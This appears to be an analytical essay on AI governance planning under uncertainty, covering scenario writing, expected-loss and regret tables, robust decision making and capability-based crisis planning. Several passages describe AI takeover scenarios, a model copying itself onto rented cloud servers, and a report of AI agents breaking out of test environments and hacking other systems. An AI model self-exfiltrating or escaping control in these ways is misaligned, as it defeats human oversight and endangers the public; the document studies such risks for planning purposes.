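A forecaster who knows only that a country has a licensing law should predict a higher chance of an accident there than in a country without one. Yet among heavy users, and also among light users, countries with the law have fewer accidents. Heavy use leads to accidents and also makes countries more likely to pass the law, so countries with the law have more accidents overall. If the countries differ in no other relevant respect, the law cuts the accident rate by ten percentage points, and repealing it because of the forecast would cause accidents.

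Forecasting researchers suggested to Alexander that AI systems could get closer to a causal answer by considering many background facts at once. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations. It would be absurd to ask a person to consider them all, but an AI could do so at moderate expense. At least one company is trying something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a fact that matters, and it can also fail if she includes the wrong one. For example, if licensing prevents accidents mainly by leading companies to use less AI, comparing only countries with equal AI use would hide most of the benefit.

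The same difficulty affects the games that Kokotajlo's team uses to explore its scenarios. In about 100 games, people have played governments, companies and AIs. Most games began with companies a few months from automating AI research, and these usually ended with superintelligent AIs that could easily take over if they were misaligned. About ten began with the United States and China already wanting an agreement like the one in AI 2040, and these went much better on average.

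The better results might come from the agreement or from starting with leaders who were willing to cooperate. The organisers could find out more by keeping the leaders equally cooperative and varying the agreement's terms. In one game of this kind, the two governments restricted computing power without requiring research transparency, so safety researchers made little progress. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over.

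Even a well-designed series of games would mostly reveal what the players expect. The person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned, so the games can't show how often real AIs would be aligned. The games are better evidence about how officials might behave under pressure, particularly if some of the players have been officials.

### The arithmetic of a story

A scenario is a chain of conditional predictions, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance once the previous ones have occurred. The chance of the whole story is

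0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17, or 17%.

Each step of a scenario can be likely even though the whole scenario probably won't happen as described, so a reader who judges every step correctly may still wrongly believe the story. Adding detail makes the scenario even less likely but easier to picture. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges that people tend to judge events more likely when they can easily imagine them. It also acknowledges that readers can't tell from a story which steps its writers are sure of, because stating that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability" would put readers off.

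A planner usually cares less about the exact scenario than about its outcome, and many scenarios can lead to the same outcome. An AI might escape human control because companies were racing, because a government took over a project and rushed it, or because thieves copied a model and removed its safeguards. If four such scenarios each have a 17% chance and no two can happen together, the outcome has at least a 68% chance. A critic therefore can't show that an outcome is improbable by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one scenario that leads to it.

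Suppose four scenarios all begin with AI automating AI research. Evidence that AI can't do this would count against all four, so they offer less independent support than four unrelated scenarios would. The scenarios may also overlap, in which case adding their probabilities counts some futures twice.

Kokotajlo complains that people who expect the world to "muddle through" rarely describe what this would look like. He is right that a description would help readers find weak points. Any detailed account of muddling through would also be improbable, but that would be no more of an argument against optimism than the improbability of AI 2027 is against pessimism.

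AI 2040 is a recommendation, so the case for it depends on how much better things would go if people followed it, even if they probably won't. Combining the team's estimates of a 5–20% chance of adoption and a 15% risk of catastrophe gives a 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe, which would make the plan a poor forecast.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% without the plan and 15% with it. Each percentage point that campaigners add to the chance of adoption would then cut the overall risk by 0.35 points. Someone who accepts the 15% figure but puts the risk without the plan at 5% would conclude that campaigning for it increases the risk. Both calculations assume that the plan causes the difference in risk.

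### What a false premise does to a plan

In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) proposes that readers can reasonably dismiss a whole scenario if a key premise is plainly absurd, much as jurors may disregard all of a witness's testimony if the witness lies about one material fact. He is inclined to dismiss AI 2040 on these grounds because he finds its economic argument weak even for someone who accepts its technological one.

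The scenario's economic figures are extreme. Economic growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, and a few years later only 8% of Americans have paid work. The average person becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s, which requires growth of about 70% a year for a decade. The world economy normally grows by about 3% a year.

Pethokoukis's rule is correct for forecasts, since one false step makes the whole story false, but it is too strict for a plan, whose parts may not all depend on the same premise. If growth turned out to be 5%, the citizens' dividend that supports people without jobs in the scenario might be unaffordable, or unnecessary because most people would still be working. Data centre inspections could still be worthwhile, because they are meant to stop a dangerous race, and that danger doesn't depend on how rich people become. A critic therefore has to work out which recommendations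 depend on the doubtful premise.

The courtroom comparison still has some force. A witness who lies once gives jurors a reason to doubt the rest of their testimony, and planners who misjudge how fast factories and robots can multiply may also have misjudged how fast inspectors could install their equipment. Such an error should cast more doubt on claims that rest on the same kind of judgement than on claims that other people have checked.

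Another objection, raised by a reader of AI Futures Project's announcement of its plan, is that the plan assumes American leaders will see AI by 2028 much as the AI safety community does, and that it omits the obvious possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies. If voters dislike those companies and both presidential candidates are competing to look tough on AI, a takeover might be more attractive than a complicated treaty. The plan should have covered this scenario, although the objection doesn't show that the plan would fail.

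### What writing a scenario can show

AI 2040 might never have received that criticism if it had been only a list of principles. This is much of its team's case for what they call scenario scrutiny, in which someone proposing a policy tries to write a plausible story where the policy makes things better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting on their incentives.

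Writing a scenario can reveal that a plan contradicts itself, even if the forecasts in it never come true. The AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had built an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing the scenario, the team realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without ways to verify compliance, many of which didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the scenario to develop verification technology, and changed their real policy priorities to match.

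Writing a scenario can expose an overlooked consequence. For example, many American strategists want to beat China to AGI. If they described the year after winning, they would have to decide whether the United States would sabotage China's projects, share the technology, or just enjoy the economic growth until China caught up.

However, a policy can fail the exercise because of the story its author picked. The group argues that making AI companies legally liable for harm wouldn't help much in AI 2027, where a company has a Chinese rival two months behind it and may soon lose control of its AI. But it accepts that liability could help if the main danger were criminals misusing AI. A reader also objected that asking whether everyone is following their incentives overlooks national leaders who act on ego or whim.

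Officials who want to test several policies need more than one scenario. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting futures. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so officials can add a policy to each and compare the results. AI 2040 is harder to use this way because its plot already depends on governments taking its authors' advice. GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of all five of its scenarios. They aren't mutually exclusive, so it would make no sense to give them probabilities that add up to 100%.

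Scenarios can also help people who do want probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts of AI catastrophes struggle mainly because they can't list what might go wrong, and they can't assign a probability to a harm that nobody has imagined. Analysts also tend to infer future risks only from past ones. The paper proposes generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically, so that analysts can then assign probabilities to them. Analysts can't prove that the resulting list is complete, however long it is, because a new scenario could still show that something was missing.

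Sarma and colleagues want planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising for a single date. Their review, which AI models largely drafted under human direction, compares AGI with a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Defence planners prepare for such events without agreeing on how likely they are, by choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding. The review recommends doing the same for AGI, with agreed triggers for reconsidering the plan.

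This advice reduces the need for exact probabilities, but planners still need rough ones. A planner can imagine far more scenarios that would matter than her staff can prepare for, and calling some of them plausible is already a loose forecast. The comparison with Taiwan is also limited, because defence planners can count the ships and missiles that both sides have now, whereas an AGI scenario may depend on systems that nobody has built. Coherence is a weaker test of such a scenario, because whoever writes it also decides what the systems can do.

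### When an "if" becomes a "when"

Nordmann objects to the many arguments he found in the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement that begin with a remote possibility and end with a demand for immediate action. He calls this habit foreshortening the conditional, and it can turn even a well-constructed scenario into a false alarm.

His clearest example concerns ageing. It is reasonable to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. The foreshortened version changes the "if" to a "when", although nobody has produced any evidence that the treatment is coming. On that version, anyone who doubts that research will conquer ageing soon is already complicit in murder.

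Both hopeful and worried arguments about AI can go wrong by treating a condition as if it were already established. It is reasonable to say "If AI could cure most diseases, delaying it would lead to more deaths", but "every month of delay kills people" assumes that AI will provide the cures. It is also reasonable to say "If AI took most jobs, governments would have to find another way to support people", but it doesn't follow that a government should start paying a universal dividend this year.

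Nordmann contrasts these arguments with the debate over global warming, in which people first asked whether the trend was real and then what could slow or stop it. He thinks ethicists who skip those questions waste a scarce resource, because concern given to incredible futures is unavailable for present problems.

Nordmann also accuses some writers of reversing the burden of proof, and one of his examples is about AI. Bostrom had argued in 2006 that assuming AI to be impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, so people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann thought Bostrom was inferring equal probability from uncertainty. That would be a mistake, since people are uncertain about many things that are very unlikely. But Bostrom concluded only that the possibility deserved consideration, which doesn't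 require equal odds.

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that banning unacceptably speculative scenarios would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. In her view, the amount of speculation is a distraction, and people should concentrate on whatever would do the most good, which could include preparing for an unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough.

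Roache is right that improbability alone is no reason to ignore a danger. But anyone who follows her advice needs at least a rough idea of how probable the danger is, and Nordmann complains that foreshortened arguments make a danger seem more probable without evidence. A planner can accept both points by taking a remote possibility seriously while stating every claim about it as a conditional.

Nordmann's own examples show how hard it is to predict which of these possibilities will materialise. In 2007 he listed both machines with enough agency to raise questions of criminal responsibility and molecular manufacturing that would bring global abundance. AI agents now carry out long tasks without supervision, and in 2026 some broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Molecular manufacturing has not brought abundance. A rule against speculation would have discouraged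 work on both technologies.

Hansson suggests in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that whether an unrealistic case is justified depends on its purpose. A moral philosopher may use one to test a principle that is supposed to hold everywhere, though she should justify assuming that it does. Unrealistic cases are harder to defend in applied ethics, where they can distract people from urgent problems. Most AI governance research is applied in this sense, because the researchers want someone to act on it.

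Lazar proposes a less strict limit than Nordmann's. He thinks ethicists should stay within a "technological horizon", meaning the futures they can understand reasonably well from what they know about present AI systems and institutions. They can ask which features of a plausible system would make particular harms or benefits more likely, and then try to change those features, without predicting everything that will happen. He considers futures in which AI agents remain unreliable for years, can use a computer about as well as a competent person, or surpass people at everything.

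The limit works well for the first two, because analysts can hold today's laws, companies and governments roughly fixed while they examine the effects. It is less clear how it applies to transformative AI, which would probably change those institutions too.

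## Choosing policies that work across many forecasts

Officials have to choose policies before anyone knows what will happen. Although the right choice can depend heavily on a forecast, people with very different forecasts should sometimes choose the same policy.

### When a decision needs a forecast

Suppose AI progress will be either fast or slow, and a government has three options. It could act strongly now, perhaps by requiring a licence for every large training run. It could wait. Or it could build capacity by hiring inspectors, drafting emergency powers and agreeing on a trigger, which is the indicator value at which officials would start using those powers. Each loss in the table combines the cost of the policy with the harm AI causes under it, so lower is better.

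| Policy | Loss if progress is fast | Loss if progress is slow | Expected loss at a 30% chance of fast progress | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act strongly now | 20 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Build capacity with an agreed trigger | 35 | 5 | 14 | 15 |

Officials would act strongly now if they knew that progress would be fast, and would wait if they knew it would be slow. Building capacity isn't the best policy in either case, so the only reason to choose it is that officials don't know how fast progress will be.

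The expected loss of a policy is the average of its losses, weighted by how probable each world is. If p is the probability of fast progress, the expected losses are:

- act strongly now: 20p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 10p
- wait: 100p
- build capacity: 35p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 30p

Building capacity is better than waiting when 5 + 30p is less than 100p, or when p is above 5/70 (about 7%). It is better than acting strongly when 5 + 30p is less than 30 − 10p, or when p is below 25/40 (62.5%). An official who puts the probability of fast progress at 15% and a colleague who puts it at 55% can therefore disagree about timelines and still vote for the same policy.

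This partly answers critics who say that governance plans depend on forecasts nobody can check, because a probability between 7% and 62.5% is a much weaker claim than a date. But it is still a claim about the future, and some people would reject it. Anyone as confident of fast progress as the AI 2027 team had become by November 2026 would probably put the probability above 62.5%. If the losses in the table are right, that person should act strongly now, while a sceptic who puts it at 3% should wait.

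An official who doesn't trust any probability could compare policies by their regret instead. A policy's regret in a given world is its loss minus the loss of the best policy in that world. If progress is fast, the lowest possible loss is 20, so the regrets are 0 for acting strongly, 80 for waiting and 15 for building capacity. If progress is slow, they are 30, 0 and 5 respectively. The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Here that is building capacity, whose maximum regret is 15.

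The value of perfect information is the amount by which a perfect forecast would reduce the expected loss. At a 30% chance of fast progress, an official without such a forecast would build capacity and expect to lose 14. With one, she would act strongly if progress were going to be fast and wait if it were going to be slow, so her expected loss would be 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0 = 6. The perfect forecast would therefore be worth 14 − 6 = 8 units to her, and no forecast could be worth more.

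Real forecasts are usually worth less than this, and a good one can be worth nothing. Suppose a study is equally likely to move her estimate from 30% to 10% or to 50%. She would build capacity after either result, so the study can't help with this decision, however accurate it is. A study with a one-third chance of moving her estimate to 80%, and a two-thirds chance of moving it to 5%, would be more useful. She would act strongly after the first result and wait after the second, and her expected loss would fall from 14 to about 10.7. (Forecasters use a similar calculation to choose which questions to ask.)

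The conclusion also depends on the assumed losses and especially on whether the trigger works. If it fails in the fast world, the government suffers the full loss of 100 and has also spent 5 on capacity it didn't use. If the trigger fails with probability f, the average loss from building capacity in the fast world is 35 + 70f. Once f is above about 21%, acting strongly has the smaller maximum regret. At a 30% chance of fast progress, building capacity keeps the lowest expected loss until f reaches about 62%. A government that builds capacity can therefore rely less on forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, but it needs a better estimate of whether it would notice in time.

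### Searching for futures in which a plan fails

Real decisions involve far more than two possible worlds. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out a method for such problems, called robust decision making, in the RAND report *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. (This is Steven Popper, not the philosopher.) They designed it for deep uncertainty, in which people don't know or can't agree on the probabilities, on how the relevant parts of the world work, or on how to value the outcomes. The aim is to find a robust policy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures.

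In 1893, the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to predict life in the 1990s. One wrote that most businesses would communicate by electric transmission. Another expected three hours to be a long day's work. Some of the commentators turned out to be good forecasters, but nobody in 1893 could have known which, so planners need to consider many futures.

Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016), in *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, divide the method into four steps:

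1. Analysts, often with the people affected, list the aims, the available policies and the main uncertainties, and choose models that connect them.
2. A computer runs the models many times under different assumptions and records how each policy performs.
3. Statistical software looks for the conditions that a policy's failures have in common.
4. Analysts compare the policies' strengths and weaknesses, redesign the weak ones, and repeat the process until they have a policy that is good enough.

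The third step partly resembles Karl Popper's idea of science. Lempert and colleagues treat "this policy always performs well" as a hypothesis and use the computer to try to falsify it by searching for a plausible future in which the policy fails. If a long search finds none, the case for the policy is stronger. But the search tests the policy only against the models, so a mistake in all of them could go undetected however many times they are run.

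*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022), two philosophers' assessment of the method, describes an early application to climate policy. Robalino and Lempert asked in 2000 whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon. There were too many combinations of assumptions for a computer to run them all, so they used a search program to pick 1,611 representative ones. They then mapped which policy was better at different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from textbook assumptions about how people learn about and adopt technology. The tax and subsidy together did better when both probabilities were moderate or high. A politician could use this result without a precise estimate of either probability, just as an official can use the range from 7% to 62.5%.

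Analysts who use robust decision making start with the policies and look for the futures in which each does badly. They bring in probabilities late, if at all, to ask how likely those futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice. Someone who maximises expected value instead starts by assigning a probability to every future, then chooses the policy with the best average result.

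Both approaches lead to building capacity at a 30% chance of fast progress, but they can give different answers at other probabilities. If an official had good evidence for a probability of 90%, acting strongly would have an expected loss of 21, and building capacity would have one of 32. Under the minimax regret rule she would still build capacity, which would raise her expected loss by 11. The dispute is over what to do when people don't understand the risks well, since, as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, the developers of robust decision making accept that people should maximise expected value when they do.

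Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether the method relies on hidden probabilities. Suppose an analyst writes 1,000 scenarios, and AI progress is slow in 900 of them. A policy of waiting will then do well in 90% of the scenarios. If she calls the policy robust for that reason, she is treating every scenario as equally likely, and the 90% reflects how many slow scenarios she wrote. Mogensen and Thorstad think this worry may be answerable. An analyst can at least reduce it by describing the futures in which a policy fails rather than counting them.

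They also ask why anyone should settle for a policy that is good enough in many futures instead of looking for the one that is best in the most futures. One possible defence comes from approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. In this analogy, each possible future is a voter. In the original example, building capacity would get no votes if each future voted only for its best policy. It could win if each future voted for every policy with a regret of 15 or less, because it would then get two votes, while acting strongly and waiting would get one each. However, the result depends on the cut-off, which somebody has to choose.

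Critics of long-range forecasting should also ask for this method's track record. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that its developers want to test whether it leads to better decisions, but the effects of the policies take decades to appear. There is evidence about how people use the tools, but none yet that the resulting policies turn out better over the long run.

### Planning a sequence of policies

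Lempert and colleagues expect most robust policies to be adaptive, meaning that officials change them in planned ways as they learn more. Kwakkel and colleagues compare robust decision making with a method built around such changes, called Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. It comes partly from work on water management in the Netherlands, where officials can't know how much the climate will change. A planner who uses it would:

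1. define what counts as success and list the main uncertainties;
2. work out the conditions under which the present policy would stop succeeding, called its tipping point, and use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arrive;
3. do the same for each policy that could replace or supplement it;
4. join the policies into pathways, in which each new policy starts when the one before it is no longer enough;
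5. choose a few preferred pathways, and decide what to do now, what to monitor and which values should trigger the next step.

In a simplified example from Kwakkel and colleagues, the present policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and officials can then choose among four actions, A to D. A and D would each meet the targets for the next century in every climate scenario. B would work for only about five more years, after which officials would have to switch to one of the others. C would work for the whole century unless climate change was severe. Officials would then have to switch to A or D, or add B. If C is cheap, officials might sensibly start with it and keep A available, without knowing whether they will need it.

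A planner who maximises expected value can also evaluate a pathway, but she needs probabilities for when each policy will reach its tipping point. A pathways planner starts with the conditions under which a policy fails, which she may understand much better than the timing. For example, an engineer can know how high a river must rise to flood a town without knowing when it will.

The method seems harder to use for AI, because replacing a policy takes time and conditions may change quickly. Suppose inspectors need two years to install monitoring equipment, and some measure of AI capability doubles every six months. The measure will double four times while they work, so the trigger for starting the installation has to be set at one-sixteenth of the dangerous level. If the doubling time shrinks to three months once the work starts, AI will reach the dangerous level after one year, a year before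 the equipment is ready.

Kwakkel and colleagues applied both methods to an imaginary river modelled on part of the Rhine delta, and concluded that they complement each other. Robust decision making helps analysts find the conditions that would make a plan fail, and pathways help them decide how the plan should change if those conditions arise. They also found that robust decision making offers no direct guidance on many of the choices analysts have to make, and that earlier choices affect the result. Two careful teams could therefore start with the same problem and recommend different policies.

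Lempert and colleagues also warn that decision-makers can pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices or leave them to somebody else. In the AI example, a government that promised to build capacity but never hired the inspectors would really be waiting, and would lose about 100 in the fast world instead of 35. Lempert and colleagues add that inflexibility can help when it forces others to make concessions. For example, a company might take a fixed rule more seriously than one it hopes officials will revise.

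### What a government would need to be able to do

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues applied similar ideas to AI emergencies. They argue that governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the ones at the top, which works badly when nobody can estimate the likelihood. Even a correct ranking may not help enough. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as happened with Covid-19.

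They propose working out which capabilities the government would need. For example, if an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, somebody would have to detect it, one agency would have to take charge, and that agency would need the legal power to make the cloud company shut the model down. A planner can see this without knowing how likely the scenario is.

Mengesha and colleagues collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyberattacks involving AI. Within each class, they chose three features with two possible values each and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the features were whether few or many people had access to the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself. They chose scenarios for variety rather than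 likelihood, and when several fitted the same combination, they took the most severe. The library has 28 or 29 scenarios (they give both figures).

This procedure is a response to an earlier failure. American officials used 15 scenarios to plan for national emergencies, and 12 of them were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

The team drew up 65 capabilities, each defined as an action applied to a target, such as cutting off access to a deployed AI system. For each capability in each scenario, they asked whether it would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could substitute for it. They then used three-point scales to rate how effective it would be and how much harm it would do to others. A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. One rule, which they call "no-regret", favours capabilities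 that help in many scenarios without doing severe harm, which is a looser standard than zero regret in every world. Another counts only capabilities that could change the course of the crisis, and a third covers only threats to humanity's existence.

The results are preliminary because the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and used its own members as raters instead of a large panel of experts. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this holds, a government could start work before it has agreed on how likely the dangers are or how much risk to accept. They recommend choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking in advance that officials have working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators.

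Most of the rules count any capability that is at least partly effective, which makes their agreement less impressive. When the team counted only capabilities that could change the course of the crisis, the ranking was very different. Mobilising institutions met this standard in only 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems met it in 32%, more than any other capability. Coordination may therefore be useful in almost all scenarios but rarely decisive in stopping a disaster.

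It is also harder to prepare one step at a time because, in some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were both useful and impossible to replace. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, all of them would work only about 28% of the time. A government that spent half the necessary money might get much less than half the protection. The team judged that governments couldn't improvise a needed capability in 62% of loss-of-control cases, compared with 36% of cyberattack cases.

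Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Most governments have never faced such crises, so the ratings of what would work are informed guesses. The ratings are also too coarse for dividing up a budget, and they describe what a government would need, not what any particular government has. A planner could use the results to decide what belongs in the capacity plan, but would have to look elsewhere for the triggers for investing in capabilities that only some futures require.

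Leaving out probabilities doesn't make the scheme neutral either. They acknowledge that counting every scenario equally turns the choice of scenarios into a hidden set of weights, but that adding explicit weights brings back the forecasting problem they wanted to avoid. They compared their library with the five futures in the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*. Every scenario in the library could happen in at least two of those futures, but the library fits the future with rapid AI progress much better than the one with slow progress.

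### A world missing from the table

The choice of worlds can reverse a recommendation even in the simple example. The original table leaves out the danger that somebody will misuse the government's new powers. Barnett and Scher conceded a similar danger in their Off Switch. Suppose that in a third world, a future leader uses the inspectors and emergency powers to crush opponents. The losses there are 95 for acting strongly, 10 for waiting and 100 for building capacity. Waiting is the best policy in that world, so the regrets are now:

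| Policy | Regret if progress is fast | Regret if progress is slow | Regret if powers are misused | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act strongly now | 0 | 30 | 85 | 85 |
| Wait | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Build capacity with an agreed trigger | 15 | 5 | 90 | 90 |

Once the planner considers this additional world, waiting has the smallest maximum regret and building capacity has the largest, even though nobody has learned anything new about the speed of AI progress. The result would be the same if that world had a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

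Lempert and colleagues knew about this weakness. They cite the statistician L. J. Savage, who described many faults of the minimax regret rule in 1950, including that it can be too sensitive to improbable disasters and that participants can manipulate it. In this case, a lobbyist who wanted the government to wait could simply suggest a world in which its powers do terrible harm, and one who wanted strong action could suggest a world in which waiting leads to a loss of 1,000.

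For this reason, Lempert and colleagues look for policies with small regret across many futures, then describe the futures in which the chosen policy fails so that people can judge how much those matter. They think leaving out an important scenario is a worse mistake than including an impossible one, because analysts can examine a scenario that seems decisive and remove it if it proves implausible. This advice is good only if someone does examine such scenarios, because under the minimax regret rule a single implausible one can determine the whole decision.

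The planner still needs a rough probability to judge how much the misuse world matters. Let m be the probability of misuse, and suppose the remaining probability is still split 30:70 between fast and slow progress. The expected loss is 14(1 − m) + 100m for building capacity and 30(1 − m) + 10m for waiting. Building capacity is better as long as m is below about 15%, so she only has to judge whether m is above or below that level.

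The planner can also change the policy. Suppose she requires officials to get a court's approval before using the emergency powers, and has the powers expire unless the legislature renews them. These safeguards make the government slower and cost more, so the losses from fast and slow progress rise to 40 and 10, but the loss from misuse falls from 100 to 30. The revised plan's maximum regret is only 20. Its expected loss is lower than the original plan's if the probability of misuse is above about 7%, and lower than that of waiting if the probability is below about 35%. Finding such an option may be the most useful result of a robustness analysis, and she would have had no reason to look for it if she hadn't listed the world where the powers are misused.

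A policy can be called robust only across the futures someone thought to include. A claim that it works "whatever happens" needs at least as much evidence as a forecast. A claim that it works in 28 specified scenarios, and fails if officials misuse it, is more modest, and other people can check it and add to it.

### When nobody knows whether a policy helps

So far, every policy in the example has had a known loss in each world. The philosopher Hilary Greaves asks in *Cluelessness* what people should do when they can't tell whether an action's long-run effects will be good or bad overall.

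She starts with a case that she thinks is less troubling than it looks. If you help an old lady across the road, you both arrive everywhere afterwards at a slightly different time. This delays other people by a few seconds, which will lead some of them to conceive different children. Those children will do different things, and the differences will spread through later generations, so the remote effects are likely to be much larger than the benefit to the old lady. We can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out, because if each effect is like an independent step forwards or backwards, the typical distance from the start after n steps grows in proportion to the square root of n.

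Greaves concludes that nobody can know whether helping the old lady will turn out better, but people can still compare the expected value of helping and not helping. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. The two possibilities should therefore get equal probability, and they cancel out in the comparison. That leaves the benefit to the old lady, which favors helping. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

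The philosopher James Lenman objected that assigning equal probabilities out of ignorance leads to contradictions. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, you could reason that it is either red or not red and give "red" a probability of one-half, or you could think of ten colours and give it one-tenth. Greaves answers that this rules out a fully general principle of indifference but not every use of one. People reasonably give heads and tails equal probability when they know nothing else about a coin.

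Her harder problem is complex cluelessness, which arises when there are real reasons to expect an action's long-run effects to be better than the alternative's, real reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example is paying for bednets, which prevent children from dying of malaria. Saving children also affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Outside funding for health care might also make governments less likely to provide it themselves. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so there is no reason to give them equal weight.

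Many AI governance proposals have both good and bad plausible effects. A public warning about dangerous AI might make companies more careful, or it might persuade more governments to join the race. An agency with the power to shut down data centres might prevent a catastrophe in 2035 and help a dictator in 2060. There is some evidence for each of these effects, and none rules out the others.

Greaves suggests representing this state of mind with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In the AI example, suppose any probability of misuse from 5% to 40% is consistent with the evidence. At 5%, the original capacity plan is best, with an expected loss of about 18, compared with about 20 for the guarded plan and 29 for waiting. At 40%, waiting is best, with an expected loss of 22, compared with about 23 for the guarded plan and about 48 for the original plan.

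Greaves considers several rules for such cases. Under the most permissive rule, a policy is acceptable unless another does better at every probability in the range. Waiting and both versions of the capacity plan are all acceptable under this rule, so it doesn't help the official much. Under the strictest rule, a policy is acceptable only if no other does better at any probability in the range. None of the three options meets that standard, but the official has to do something. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate whether any of the three is acceptable.

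Mogensen and Thorstad object to the permissive rule because it can allow a policy that is best at one arbitrary probability and terrible at others. Comparing policies across the whole range of probabilities gives the official more guidance. The guarded plan is at most about 1.4 units worse than the best alternative, while the original plan can be 26 units worse and waiting can be about 11 units worse.

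A robust policy can be a good response to cluelessness about probabilities, but it helps much less if nobody can estimate the losses. To compare policies, an analyst needs some estimate of how each performs in every scenario, even if she tries several models. If she can't say whether creating the agency would make the world of 2060 better or worse, searching through a million scenarios won't tell her, because the result would depend on the answer she assumed when she wrote the model.

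Some readers think Greaves overstates the problem, and others think she understates it. She describes a sceptic who says that rational people should settle on their own probabilities, maximise expected value and stop worrying, and she allows that this may turn out to be right. This approach would produce a decision, but two officials with the same evidence could settle on probabilities of 5% and 40% and reach opposite conclusions about the original plan, and neither could point to a mistake the other had made.

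*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If this is right, even supposedly simple cases, such as helping the old lady, would need a better defence.

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, one reader objected that arguments about cluelessness merely restate that the world is complex and that people should think carefully before acting. Economists, for example, respond to unreliable comparisons between countries by finding better methods. The reader added that similar arguments would apply to self-interest, yet nobody concludes that they might as well walk into the road without looking. Another reader found the comparison interesting but not very convincing.

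The comparison with self-interest doesn't seem to work for the long-run future. A person who steps in front of a car can expect an immediate harm that outweighs almost anything else that might happen later in their life, whereas the immediate effects of an AI policy may be small compared with its effects over the following centuries. But the reader is right that research could reduce some of this ignorance. Historians could study how often governments have abused emergency powers, and whether courts and expiry dates made abuse less common. They couldn't discover the effects of an AI agency in 2100, but if their work narrowed the estimated probability of misuse from 5–40% to 10–30%, the guarded plan would have the lowest expected loss throughout the range.

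## Levers: claims about who can change the outcome

A government that plans to use emergency powers over AI is assuming that the powers would work. Researchers can check much of that assumption now, even if they disagree about how fast AI will progress. The claim that something is a lever, such as "the US government can slow a dangerous AI project by cutting off its chips", contains four smaller claims:

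1. A named actor has the power to act, which takes legal authority and also enough staff and information to use it.
2. The action changes its target. Here, a project with fewer chips would have to progress more slowly.
3. Others can't easily get round it, for example by smuggling chips or renting them abroad.
4. The side effects are tolerable.

Lawyers can investigate the first claim by reading the statute and looking at how officials have used it. Engineers can investigate the second by comparing projects that had many chips with similar projects that had few, and testers can investigate the third by trying to cheat. The fourth is partly a value judgement. The lever works only if all four are true, so good evidence of legal authority can't make up for easy smuggling.

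Testing these claims doesn't require a date for transformative AI. Whether the Commerce Department has the authority to stop a shipment of chips doesn't depend on whether transformative AI is coming in 2028 or 2060. Similarly, a building inspector can test a sprinkler without predicting when there will be a fire. But a sprinkler that works today may have rusted by the time of the fire, so anyone who relies on it is also making a forecast.

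Suppose a law lets inspectors stop unlicensed training on any cluster of 10,000 chips or more, and training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. The law stops covering such models once they can be trained on fewer than 10,000 chips. If better algorithms halve the number needed every year, that takes about 3.3 years. If the number falls 60-fold a year, in line with MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress, it takes about seven months. A planner who relies on this law needs to know whether the danger will arrive before the law stops working, or whether the legislature will lower the limit in time, but she doesn't need to know when the danger will arrive.

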